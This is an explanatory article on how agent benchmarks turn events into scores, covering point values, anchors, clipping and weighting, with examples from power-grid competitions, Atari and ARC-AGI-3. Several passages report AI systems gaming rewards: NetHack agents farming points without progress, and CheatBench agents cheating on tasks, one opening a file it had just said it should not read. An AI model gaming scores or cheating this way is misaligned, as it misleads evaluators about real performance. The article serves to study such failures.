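# Scoring functions for agent benchmarks and how their point values shape behaviour

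## From events to a score

An agent benchmark is a standard test for software that acts over many steps, such as a program that drives a simulated car, defends a computer network or processes a shop's orders. Driving has no answer key to grade against, so evaluators decide which events during a run matter, assign points to them and add the points up. Evaluators use the total to rank agents, and developers try to raise it. Point values that work well for ranking agents can fail badly as a target for developers.

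### Runs, events and points

A run is one attempt at the task, which lasts until the task ends or time runs out. Researchers often call the attempt an "episode" and the record of what happened in it a "trajectory". An event is anything in the run that the benchmark detects and assigns points to, such as a delivery, a collision or a time step. The point value, or reward constant, is the fixed number of points for one kind of event. The raw score is the sum of all the points in a run.

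The table of events can be short. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) uses the table from CAGE 2, a 2022 competition in automated network defence. A defending program loses between 0.1 and 1 point when an attacker gains administrator access to a machine, depending on how critical the machine is. It loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the network's most important server, and 1 point whenever it restores a machine, because restoring disrupts the people who use the network. No event earns points, so the best possible total is 0. The small grid puzzles in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) give +50 for reaching the goal and -1 for every time step, with a limit of 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal after ten steps ends with about 40, and one that never reaches it can end with -100.

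In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 20 orders for a shop. It gets +5 points for each correct order, -10 for each wrong one and 0 for each one it skips.

| What the agent does | Correct | Wrong | Skipped | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every order right | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Attempts only the ten easy orders | 9 | 1 | 10 | 35 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Attempts every order, gets 12 right | 12 | 8 | 0 | -20 |
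| Gets every order wrong | 0 | 20 | 0 | -200 |

Twelve right out of 20 looks like moderate competence. Yet the 12 correct orders bring in 60 points and the 8 mistakes cost 80, so this agent finishes below one that never starts. (These are raw scores; many benchmarks go on to rescale them to a range such as 0 to 100.)

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Attempting everything is a policy, and so is doing nothing, which is called the idle policy. Two agents can have the same skill but follow different policies. Suppose that ten of the orders are easy and ten are hard, and that the agent with 12 right made one mistake on the easy orders and seven on the hard ones. The agent that attempts only the easy orders then has the same skill, but it scores 55 points more because it leaves the hard ones alone.

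A run's score also depends on luck. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each order, attempting all 20, averages -1 point per order and -20 per run. But each success in place of a failure adds 15 points to the total, so a run with 14 correct orders ends at +10 and a run with 10 correct ends at -50. If the orders succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of a single run is about 33 points. Evaluators therefore care about the expected score, the average that a policy would reach over infinitely many runs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy, τ a run and G(τ) the sum of the points in that run. Evaluators can't observe J directly, but the mean of G over many runs is an unbiased estimate of it. Scores vary widely between runs in practice too. The defender that Bates and colleagues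 used as their baseline, a retrained version of the CAGE 2 winner, averaged -15.993 over runs of 100 steps against one scripted attacker, with a standard deviation of 5.491, so a single run of -11 or -21 would have been unremarkable.

### Outcome, scoring function, reward function

Discussions of benchmarks often conflate three things that can differ: the outcome the designers want, the scoring function and the reward function. The scoring function is the rule evaluators use to turn a run into a number for comparison. The reward function supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives numbers in return and shifts towards the actions that brought higher totals.

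In the shop, the outcome is that customers receive what they ordered and come back. The scoring function is the table of +5, -10 and 0. The developer may well train the agent on a different score, such as one with an extra point for each item packed correctly, because an untrained agent that gets every order wrong learns little when every score is -10.

In the computer game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it out, which the game calls Ascension. Software can easily detect Ascension, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it happens too rarely for a program to learn from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's own score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and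 killed monsters repeatedly, making no progress towards Ascension.

NetHack is unusual because anyone can check whether the wanted outcome occurred. Leike and colleagues had to specify the outcome themselves. Each of their puzzles has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers actually want. In one puzzle, the agent can push a box out of its way while walking to the goal. The visible reward depends only on arrival and time, but the hidden function also deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can get it out. The researchers acknowledge that a written performance function is a laboratory convenience. In real applications, it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the agent nor the designer can consult it. If the designer tries to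 write it down, the result is another scoring function, which can also be wrong.

Sometimes the same function serves as both the score and the training reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies one rule to short factual questions, both to compare all its methods and to train some of them. At a strictness setting of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a mistake scores −0.85 and "I don't know" scores 0. Bates and colleagues kept the two functions separate. They trained defenders on altered penalties and also recorded what the original CAGE 2 table would have given for the same behaviour. Comparing training rewards alone can be meaningless, because in one of their variants the defender received +0.1 for each step that would normally bring 0, which could add up to 10 points to a 100-step run with no change in how well the network was defended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement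 Learning* (2026) also recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward.

### How a score comes to shape behaviour

A score affects behaviour only when a person or a training program acts on it, and training is the most direct route. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small language model on logic puzzles with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They repeated the training with different penalties and kept nearly everything else the same. (The shop's point values have the same proportions as their penalty of 2.) With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, its wrong answers fell below 2%, and the puzzles it declined were mostly hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything, which is the idle policy again. This is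 good evidence that the penalty caused the change in behaviour, though it comes from one small model and an artificial kind of puzzle.

Selection does not require the agent to learn from the score. Developers make several versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score, as Mohamadi and colleagues did when they chose among saved versions of a mathematics model. Public competitions select agents the same way. Developers also adjust the reward function after seeing the result. Knox and colleagues heard from eight groups that had published papers on automated driving, and all eight had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

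Because selection works on finished behaviour, changing one point value can favour a different agent even though no agent has changed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether language-model agents hold back when they should. In 17.8% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent took no critical action but also gave the user no explanation, which the benchmark counts as failure. Giving these silent runs half credit barely changed the ranking of 17 models (rank correlation 0.958). Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809 and raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 percentage points. Counting silence as failure is reasonable because it gives the user nothing to act on, but anyone who uses the table to pick a model is relying on that scoring choice.

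Developers can also write the scoring rules into a language-model agent's instructions, but this is much less dependable than training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. On school mathematics problems the models hardly ever abstained, and their rate of wrong answers stayed roughly flat as the penalty rose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the wording of such instructions separately from the numbers in them, using 12 versions of small open models. A line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8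 percentage points.

However, Moon cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Stating the task's purpose plainly can also help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the grid puzzles. When they told one model that its job in a boat race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from -9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the 48.42 that a reasoning model from the same family reached without being told. Stated rules therefore have some influence, but how much depends on whether the model can apply them, and a change in behaviour after a change in the instructions is weak evidence that the point values caused it.

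### When a crude score stops being harmless

Suppose every agent the shop tests attempts all 20 orders. With c correct orders, the raw score is 5c - 10(20 - c), or 15c - 200, so more correct orders always mean a higher score. The ranking would stay the same if the owner replaced -10 with -1 or -50, so she can choose any penalty if she only uses the score to rank agents.

Now a developer trains an agent on this score and lets it skip orders. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and cannot tell easy orders from hard ones, its best policy is to skip them all and score 0, because attempting them all has an expected score of -20. With a penalty of -5, attempting them all would have an expected score of +20. Whether the agent serves the owner's customers therefore depends on a penalty she picked on a whim. The chance of success above which attempting an order raises the expected score is called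 the break-even probability. A penalty of -10 is reasonable if a wrong order really does cost the shop twice what a correct one brings in, since an agent this unreliable should then stop taking orders. It is a problem if the owner chose -10 only to show that mistakes are bad.

Goodhart's law is the general observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more exact definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. In their definition, a proxy is a stand-in for the true reward that correlates with it as long as agents follow some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The shop's points fit this definition. They correlate with correct orders while the agent attempts every order, but the policy that maximises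 points serves nobody, which leaves an owner who would rather have 12 satisfied customers and 8 complaints than an idle shop worse off.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises a broader definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one policy above another that is truly better. Most practical scores are probably hackable in this sense. But a misranked pair does no damage if no developer or training program ever comes near it, so Laidlaw's definition seems more useful for judging a benchmark, since it concerns the policy that optimisation reaches.

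Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means getting a high score through behaviour that the designers did not want. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the points themselves are at fault from cases where the agent exploits a gap in its environment, such as a bug in the simulator, though they admit that the border is fuzzy. Badly chosen point values fall into the first category.

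Knox and colleagues object to both terms, which they think unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed rule. Dharna and colleagues argue similarly about NetHack that the agents could not have known anyone disapproved of their camping in the early levels, and that the fault lay in using game score as a substitute for progress. The objection seems right for agents that have only the points to go on. It is also useful in practice, because it leads the designer to re-examine the point values instead of the agent.

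It carries less weight for language-model agents that can understand what a task is for. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine such agents assignments that made clear they were expected to work honestly but left an easy opportunity to cheat, and measured overall cheating rates from 11.2% to 77.9%. One agent, asked to design a protein, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next step. The designers' wording still mattered. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best chess algorithms with a request to demonstrate chess ability against other players.

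## What zero and one hundred mean

The shop's raw scores can fall anywhere between -200 and 100. Someone who hears only that an agent scored 35 can't tell whether that is good, and can't set it beside a score from a benchmark whose totals run into the thousands. Evaluators therefore usually rescale. They choose two reference performances, called anchors, place one at 0 and the other at 100, and put every other run on the straight line through them:

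normalised score = 100 × (raw score - low anchor) / (high anchor - low anchor)

The low anchor is the poorer performance, even when its raw number is larger. If the raw result is a cost, the poor reference might be 600 and the good one 100. A run that costs 350 then scores 100 × (350 - 600) / (100 - 600) = 50. The score is positive because both differences are negative.

### Choosing the anchors

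Some evaluators set zero at the score of the worst possible run, which they can often calculate from the table of points. Others use the score of an agent that acts at random, which shows how many points can be earned without skill. An idle policy, which does nothing, and a baseline solution, an existing program that does the task tolerably, are also common choices. One hundred is usually the score of a human or of the best possible run.

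The choice matters a good deal in the shop. Suppose an experienced assistant gets 17 orders right, gets one wrong and skips two, for a raw score of 75.

| What the agent does | Raw score | Worst case = 0, perfection = 100 | Idle = 0, perfection = 100 | Idle = 0, assistant = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every order right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 133.3 |
| Attempts only the ten easy orders | 35 | 78.3 | 35 | 46.7 |
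| Does nothing | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts every order, gets 12 right | -20 | 60 | -20 | -26.7 |
| Gets every order wrong | -200 | 0 | -200 | -266.7 |

If 0 is the worst case, an agent that gets 12 orders right scores 60, which looks like a pass. Idling scores 66.7 on the same scale, so the owner would lose less by closing the shop, but she can't tell that from the 60 alone. Nobody builds an agent that gets every order wrong, so the lower part of the scale stays nearly empty and all the realistic agents score close together near the top. If 0 is the idle policy's score instead, the agent's score is negative, which immediately shows that it does worse than idling.

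The agents rank in the same order in every column. Changing the anchors only multiplies each raw score by a positive constant and adds another constant, so on a single task it can't change which policy has the highest expected score.

Evaluators often clip scores to keep them between 0 and 100, which means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the owner sets the idle policy's score at 0 and clips there, an agent that does nothing, an agent that scores -20 and an agent that scores -200 all end up with 0, even though a customer would notice the difference between them.

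Clipping each run's score at 0 before averaging also rewards gambling. The agent that succeeds on 60% of its orders and attempts all 20 averages -20, but if orders succeed or fail independently, about a quarter of its runs end above zero. Clipping keeps those scores and raises the negative ones to 0, so the agent's average becomes about 5.4, higher than the idle agent's. Averaging before clipping would avoid this, although it would still hide how bad the agent is.

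### Four anchors for a power grid

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions that RTE, the operator of the French transmission grid, started in 2019. In most editions, an agent manages a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. It can switch connections, which costs next to nothing, or pay power stations to change their output. If a line carries too much current for too long, it disconnects and its load moves to other lines, which can then fail too. The run ends as soon as any consumer loses supply.

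In *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) report that a grid left in its normal layout copes most of the time, and that random switching does much worse. But their scoring function for the first edition of the challenge didn't tie any point on its scale to the score of an agent that does nothing. At each step a line earned 1 - (1 - m)² points, where m is the unused share of its capacity, so a line at half its limit earned 0.75 and a line at 90% earned 0.19. The score was the sum over all lines and steps, or 0 for any scenario in which the grid failed. The leaderboard on CodaLab's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2019) has entries such as 83907.11 and 22944.91. Without the do-nothing agent's total, an outsider can't tell how much of the 83,907 came from leaving the grid alone.

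Later editions measured cost instead, which *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) divides into three parts. The cost of losses is the price of the electricity that the lines turn into heat. The cost of operation covers the agent's own actions, such as changing a power station's output. The cost of a blackout is much larger than the other two, because it is the price of all the electricity that consumers would otherwise have received from then until the end of the scenario.

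The organisers of the 2020 competition used four anchors to turn cost into a score, as described in their retrospective, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). The costs in this table are invented to show how the conversion works.

| Reference performance | Score | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | -100 | 1,000 |
| Idle policy | 0 | 600 |
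| Scenario completed safely | 80 | 100 |
| Completed at a further 20% less cost | 100 | 80 |

The score changes linearly between neighbouring anchors. An agent that costs 350 is halfway between the idle policy and safe completion, so it scores 40. Saving another 10 units would raise its score by 1.6 points. The same saving would add 10 points for an agent that already completes the scenario at a cost of 100. The amount of money that a ten-point difference represents therefore depends on where the agents are on the scale.

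The source code of Grid2Op, the simulator that RTE wrote for the competitions, shows how the anchors are calculated. The code sets the bottom of the range by pricing the whole scenario's consumption at the rate of the most expensive generator. It sets the 80 mark by running a simple line-reconnecting agent in a special version of the simulation where overloaded lines never disconnect. "Completed safely" is therefore an estimate of what a trouble-free week would cost, and no agent has to achieve it under the real rules. A cost beyond either end of the range scores exactly -100 or 100.

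In easy scenarios, where the idle agent also finishes, the scale has no 80 mark, only -100, 0 and 100. In *Score Issue*, djmax008 (2020), a participant in a practice competition, was puzzled by a score of "-0.0" for their agent, which had kept the grid running to the end. An organiser replied that this was not a bug, because doing nothing would also have finished that scenario and the agent hadn't reduced the losses.

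With the invented costs, an agent that blacks out late in a hard scenario, at a cost of 200, scores 64, while an agent that completes an easy one can score 0. Within one scenario, where both agents face the same anchors, finishing always beats failing, as Serré and colleagues point out, but this doesn't hold between scenarios. The idle anchor measures what an agent adds, which seems right when most weeks need little intervention, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent prevented a blackout.

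The winner of one track in 2020 averaged 59.26 over 24 scenarios, and the same team won the other track with 51.06. These averages are not percentages, and many different mixtures of results could produce similar ones. For example, an agent would average 60 if it completed eighteen hard scenarios at 80 each and scored at the idle agent's level on the other six. Marot and colleagues also describe one winning performance as superhuman, but the score can't support that claim because no human operator's performance sets any point on the scale.

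The anchor for a score of 100 may also be wrong. Grid2Op's code is meant to compute energy losses as production minus consumption, then set the cost that earns 100 at 80% of the result. In the published version, the line that should load the production figures appears to load consumption a second time. If so, the difference is always zero, and a score of 100 requires a cost of zero, which is impossible because lines always lose some energy. An agent whose cost was 20% below that of safe completion would get 84 points instead of 100. The code alone doesn't show whether the organisers ranked anyone with this version.

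### The same scale in other editions and papers

In 2021 the organisers wanted agents to warn a human operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a total score weighted 70% on operating cost and 30% on alarms. An agent that avoids failure gets the full 100 alarm points, while one that blacks out without a valid warning gets -200. If an agent blacks out after a valid warning, its points depend on when the warning came and which part of the grid it named. A warning that names the right area earns 100 points if it comes 35 minutes ahead and 40 if it comes 20 minutes ahead. Naming the wrong area cuts either figure by a third.

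This moved the zero point, provided that the operating-cost part kept its old anchors. The idle agent never sends an alarm. If it gets through the scenario, it scores 0 for cost and 100 for alarms, for a weighted total of 30. If the grid fails, it scores 0 for cost and -200 for alarms, for a total of -60. Zero no longer corresponds to any particular performance, and the lowest possible total drops to -130. The 2023 edition added a score for using renewable energy, and its lowest possible total is -150 under the weights and floors in the code of Grid2Op (2023). The 2022 edition, by contrast, kept the range from -100 to 100 with the idle agent at 0.

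Researchers who reuse the scale don't always define it the same way. The survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual four anchors but assigns 100 to an oracle, an agent with ideal knowledge that optimises all energy losses, rather than to a 20% saving. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, omit the anchor at 80 and scale scores linearly from the idle agent's cost to the top anchor. Their text sets 100 at a saving of 80% over the idle agent, while the caption of their results figure sets it at 20%. An agent that saves 20% would score 25 by the text and 100 by the caption. Grid2Op multiplies the losses by 0.8 to set its top anchor, which suggests that somebody misread "down to 80%" as "down by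 80%". A reader can't interpret the scores in that figure without knowing which anchor produced them.

### One games tester and the Atari scores

For years the best-known human anchor was a single professional games tester. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a program called DQN on 49 Atari 2600 games. Scores aren't comparable across games, so the researchers set random play at 0% and the tester's play at 100%. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, without sound. DQN scored more than 75% on 29 games, which the researchers counted as comparable to human play.

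On some games the percentages were enormous. The table compares results on three of these games with the world records that later researchers used as an anchor. The last column applies the same formula to DQN's original scores.

| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | DQN, tester = 100% | World record | DQN, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% | 89,218,328 | 0.03% |
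| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% | 100 | 72% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% | 864 | 46% |

In Video Pinball the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points. That gap is the denominator of the formula, so every 1,041 points a program scores above random play count as another 100%. The tester could easily have scored 1,000 points less on another day, and the same DQN result would then have come out at about 64,000%. A huge percentage can therefore mean either that the program played superbly or that the human barely beat random play.

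Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed world records as the human anchor and found that leading programs were far below them on most games. This anchor makes the denominator larger, so small differences in human play matter much less. It is also unfair in a new way, because record holders may play for many hours, and a program that has to stop after five or even thirty minutes can't build up such a total. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore also argued for dropping the time limit.

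The older anchor, the standard human baseline, stayed in use alongside world records. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported the first program to beat that baseline on all 57 games. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) recommended normalising by the record and clipping at 100%, so that a very high score on one game can't make up for low scores on others. Clipping is easier to defend at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Little is lost by treating a program that doubles a world record as if it had only matched it, but clipping at zero hides scores worse than random play, which point to a fault the developer needs to see.

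### Baselines as anchors in AI research tasks

Human players are expensive to recruit, and for some tasks an existing program is a more useful comparison. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents ten research projects, each with a working method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours to improve the method. The researchers then ran the resulting code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the model it produced.

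They use three anchors. A score of 0 stands for an uninformative model, such as one that guesses, 0.1 stands for the project's original method, and 1.0 stands for the best value that the measure allows. For a result x, the score is

- 0.1 × (x - uninformative) / (baseline - uninformative), up to the baseline
- 0.1 + 0.9 × (x - baseline) / (optimum - baseline), above the baseline

and the researchers clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. One task is to train a model that picks the better of two answers. Guessing gets 50% right, the original method 74.9% and a perfect model 100%. An agent that reached 77.1% scored 0.179, and one that fell to 71.6% scored 0.087.

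One percentage point gained above the baseline thus changes the score about nine times as much as one lost below it. An agent whose changes raise accuracy by five points half the time and lower it by five points the other half achieves nothing on average. It still scores about 0.18, against 0.1 for an agent that leaves the method alone. That may be acceptable in research, where people can throw away a failed idea and keep a good one. But Chi and colleagues also intend the score as a training signal, and an agent trained on it would learn to take risks. They chose a graded scale over pass or fail partly so that an agent could learn from attempts that don't beat the baseline.

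Scoring on a straight line between anchors also requires a suitable unit. Another task asks for a smaller version of a language model and measures it by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better and equals 1 for perfect prediction. One submission reduced perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the distance to 1. But perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, so Chi and colleagues take its logarithm first. With the same run and the same two anchors, the error falls from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the distance to zero, and the submission scores 0.37.

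Clipping also hides some failures here. In the answer-picking task, one agent produced a model that was right only 38.3% of the time, clearly worse than guessing. The agent scored 0, the same as agents that returned no model.

Over all tasks the average was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, reached 0.250. Chi and colleagues conclude that even the best system closed less than a fifth of the distance between the existing methods and the optimum. The arithmetic is right, but the optimum is the limit of the measure, and nobody has shown that any method can reach it in 12 hours. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require a model to predict every word of ordinary text with certainty. Some agents did reach a perfect 1.0 on a different task, solving puzzles over several moves. A low average can therefore reflect impossible targets as well as the agents' shortcomings.

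*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from the evaluation organisation METR, avoids using an unreachable optimum as its top anchor. Its seven tasks also concern AI research, such as making a training script run faster. Each task's scale puts the starting solution given to every participant at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1, and participants who beat the reference score above 1. Human experts attempted the same tasks, but their results don't define the scale. Of their eight-hour attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference. These results show that 1 is hard but attainable, and most benchmarks lack such evidence for their top anchors. However, the scale depends on how much effort the developers put into the reference solution, and a weaker reference on one task would raise everyone's score on it.

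### Which statements a scale supports

Wijk and colleagues reported that the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours. On their scale, this means the agents covered four times as much of the distance from the starting solution to the reference, which doesn't imply that their scripts ran four times as fast.

"Twice as good" only makes sense if zero means none of what is being measured. In the shop, if idling is the zero, an agent with 70 raw points has earned twice as much as one with 35. If the worst case is 0 instead, the same two agents get 90 and 78.3, so their scores no longer have a 2:1 ratio. On the 2020 power-grid scale, even ratios of improvements are unreliable because the slope changes at the anchors. With the invented costs, an agent at 80 has twice the savings over the idle policy of one at 40 (500 against 250), but an agent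 at 90 has only about 1.8 times the savings of one at 45 (510 against 281).

A claim of "human level" performance requires a human score on the scale and a description of who set it. A player with two hours' practice, a world-record holder and a median volunteer give three different levels. ARC-AGI-3, a recent set of puzzle games, bases its human baseline on how few actions people needed. AI4AI-Bench has no human anchor, and Chi and colleagues say explicitly that it makes no claim about human performance. Calling a task "solved" requires a top anchor at the best possible run and an agent that reaches it reliably. Beating a human isn't enough, as Video Pinball shows, and a clipped score of 100 may only mean that the scale stops at 100.

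Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, measures performance in dollars, and nobody knows the most that a perfect manager could earn. Dollar results can still be compared as ratios, as long as the evaluators say whether they are counting total money or profit. If two agents each start with $500 and finish with $1,000 and $1,500, the second has one and a half times as much money but has made twice the profit. Evaluators can't express either result as a percentage of the maximum, and they can only find out that $1,500 was a poor result if another agent earns more.

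## Weighting and averaging: how levels and tasks become one number

Two anchors are enough to put a single task on a scale from 0 to 100. Most benchmarks have dozens of tasks, often divided into levels, so evaluators must decide how much each task and level counts before they can publish one score per agent. Their choices can reverse a ranking even if everyone agrees on what each agent did on each task.

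### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released a collection of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gives no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The benchmark counts the agent's actions, such as key presses and clicks, and compares the total with that of first-time human players.

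Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, set out the current rule, which has three steps:

- level score = (human actions / agent actions)², but at most 1.15, and 0 for an unfinished level
- game score = weighted average of the level scores, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2 and so on, but at most the weighted share of levels that the agent finished
- total = average of all game scores × 100

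In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so level 1 counts for a fifteenth of the score and level 5 for a third. The limit on the game score stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by finishing the early ones quickly. Without it, scoring the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first three levels would give a game score of 46%. The limit reduces this to 40%.

Suppose one agent finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. It scores (1/2)² = 25% on every level and therefore 25% on the game. Another agent finishes the first three levels in the same number of actions as the baseline, then gets stuck, and scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. These two agents would score quite differently under other plausible rules.

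| Rule | Finishes five levels with twice the human actions | Finishes three levels at human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, later levels weigh more (official rule) | 25% | 40% |
| Not squared, later levels weigh more | 50% | 40% |
| Squared, equal weights | 25% | 60% |
| Not squared, equal weights | 50% | 60% |
| Share of games finished | 100% | 0% |

The slow agent solved the whole game, including the hardest levels, which the fast agent never reached. To match the fast agent's score, it would have to cut its count to about 1.58 times the human count under the official rule, or to 2.5 times without the square.

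The designers adapted the rule from robot navigation, where evaluators weight success by the length of the path. They score levels separately because levels differ greatly in length. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so an agent that wasted a tenth of its actions on level 6 would waste as many as a person needs to finish level 1. Later levels count more because a player can sometimes get through the early ones by luck. Without the cap, an agent that found a bug and finished a 20-action level in two actions would get a ratio of 10, which would outweigh every other level in the game.

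The designers squared the ratio of human to agent actions because they thought 50 points too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human. Squaring separates agents that are close to human efficiency, since going from the human number of actions to twice that number lowers the score by 75 points. But it leaves weak agents with similar scores. An agent that takes five times the human number of actions scores only about two points lower than one that takes four times.

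A finished level earns at least about 4%, because ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human action count. The organisers introduced this limit to save money, since evaluating one frontier model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that would have needed six times the human count gets 0 instead of 2.8%. It loses little on that level, but it also never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues allowed one model 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game instead of the official limits, its score rose from 47.32 to 51.66.

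### What the launch scores meant

The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok 4.20 0.00%. ARC Prize (2026) compared a score of 0.26% for frontier AI with 100% for humans in its announcement.

These scores come from the Semi-Private set, 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the public site so that developers can't prepare for them. If each game has five levels, a model would score about 0.37% by finishing level 1 at human pace in three games and failing everywhere else. Another model would score about the same by finishing level 1 in all 55 games and level 2 in 11 of them, all at the slowest permitted pace. A developer would want to know which had happened, because only the second model has understood something about every game.

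momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a comment on a discussion forum, calls the contrast between humans and AI "basically p-hacking", which means trying out analyses until one gives the desired result. The metric punishes anything below human efficiency and can't register anything much above it, so momom2 considers it close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The arithmetic supports only part of this. With the cut-off at five times the human count, squaring can lower a score by a factor of five at most. Without the square, the best launch score could therefore not have exceeded about 1.9%, and the models really had finished few levels.

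The criticism of the human figure is stronger. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and accepted the game if at least two finished every level. The original baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions any tester needed. To score 100% on a game, a person had to match or beat that baseline on every level, and most testers presumably didn't. "Humans score 100%" means that some people could finish each game, which is useful to know, but it isn't an average human score.

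The testers also had different incentives from the agents. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved, with no reward for saving actions. A few quickly gave up on hard games and moved on to easy ones, like the shop's agent that attempts only easy orders. The organisers excluded these testers' sessions.

### The April rescoring

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records two changes to the rule on April 14. The human baseline became the median player on each level instead of the second-best, and the cap rose from 1.0 to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually efficient person should no longer define the baseline, and that a single weak level had been lowering the scores of players who did well on the rest of a game.

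If an even number of people finished a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results as the baseline. With four finishers, that is the third-best result. With two or three, the baseline is still the second-best, so it changed only on levels with at least four finishers.

After the change, the best launch score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%. It now belonged to Claude Opus 4.6, whose score had doubled from 0.25%. Because the rule squares the ratio, raising the baseline by 41%, for example from 10 actions to about 14, doubles the score of an agent that plays no better, provided it stays below the cap. Opus overtook Gemini presumably because the baseline rose more on the levels that Opus had finished.

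Raising the cap from 1.0 to 1.15 also made the organisers' published formula inconsistent with their explanation in words. The formula caps the ratio of human to agent actions and then squares it. This made no difference with a cap of 1.0, but with a cap of 1.15 a level could earn 1.15² = 132%. The explanation caps the level score itself at 115%, and so do Han and colleagues, who used the official scorer. The difference can matter near the top of the scale. An agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels of a game and 60% on the fifth would score 96.7% if the cap applies to the level score and 100% if it applies to the ratio.

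### The same model in different harnesses

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its actions and stores its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

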